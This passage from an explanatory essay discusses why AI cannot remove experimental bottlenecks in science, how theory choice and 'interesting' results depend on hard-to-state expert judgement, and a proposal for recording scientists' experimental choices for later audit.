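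In the Chalmers study, each hypothesis had its own plate of yeast, which grew for 20 hours. Testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take about four and a half years of growing time alone, and yeast is cheap and grows quickly. Better software doesn't remove the wait for experiments. Claude has designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, but two outside companies had to make and test them, which still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. Finding out whether ripasudil preserves sight would take far longer, because the disease progresses over years.

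The results also leave room for doubt. For drug D, it would take three independent and equally favourable trials to raise the probability of H to 0.94, whereas a proof checker needs only one run to check a proof. Even a clear result can leave the mechanism unresolved, as it did with spermine.

More machines can reduce the wait. Genesis, a robot scientist that Gower and colleagues describe, has 1,000 small computer-controlled chambers for growing cells. Reusing old results also helps, as it did with proline, and simulations can remove weak candidates before laboratory work begins. Trials in patients will remain slow because none of these methods can make a disease progress faster. Good records can still prevent waste, because a laboratory that can see exactly what an earlier experiment tested, and under which conditions, need not repeat it to find out.

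### Judgement that experts cannot write down

Scientists also have to decide which results are interesting and which theory is better, and they often can't state the rule they use. Gower and colleagues list six qualities that philosophers think scientists value in a theory, including accuracy, simplicity, breadth and the ability to lead to further research. Scientists disagree about how much each one matters. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that even two scientists who agreed on this could reach different verdicts, because they might apply the same quality differently.

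Programmers can turn some of these qualities into mathematics. One approach to simplicity treats a theory as a message that has to describe both itself and the data. If the information in an event E is *I*(E) = −log₂ *P*(E), the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest total:

*I*(H and D) = *I*(H) + *I*(D | H)

A complicated hypothesis makes the first term larger, so it is justified only if it reduces the second term by more. The formula makes this trade-off explicit, but someone has to choose a prior probability for each hypothesis, which requires some of the judgement the formula was meant to replace.

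The alternative is to let a model learn expert judgement from examples. Anthropic's scientists asked agents for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases without defining "interesting", and the agents picked out a pattern that the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called "genuinely intriguing". A model can therefore apply a standard that nobody has written down. But Gower and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how such models were trained and cannot properly question them, so they can't tell which biases the models learned along with the standard.

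Zitnik suggests that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. This leaves the hardest judgements with people, who may not be able to explain them fully either. But before each experiment, they could still write down the option they chose, the ones they passed over and the result they expected. After a few hundred experiments, an auditor could compare those choices with the results to see whose sense of what was interesting had been worth following.
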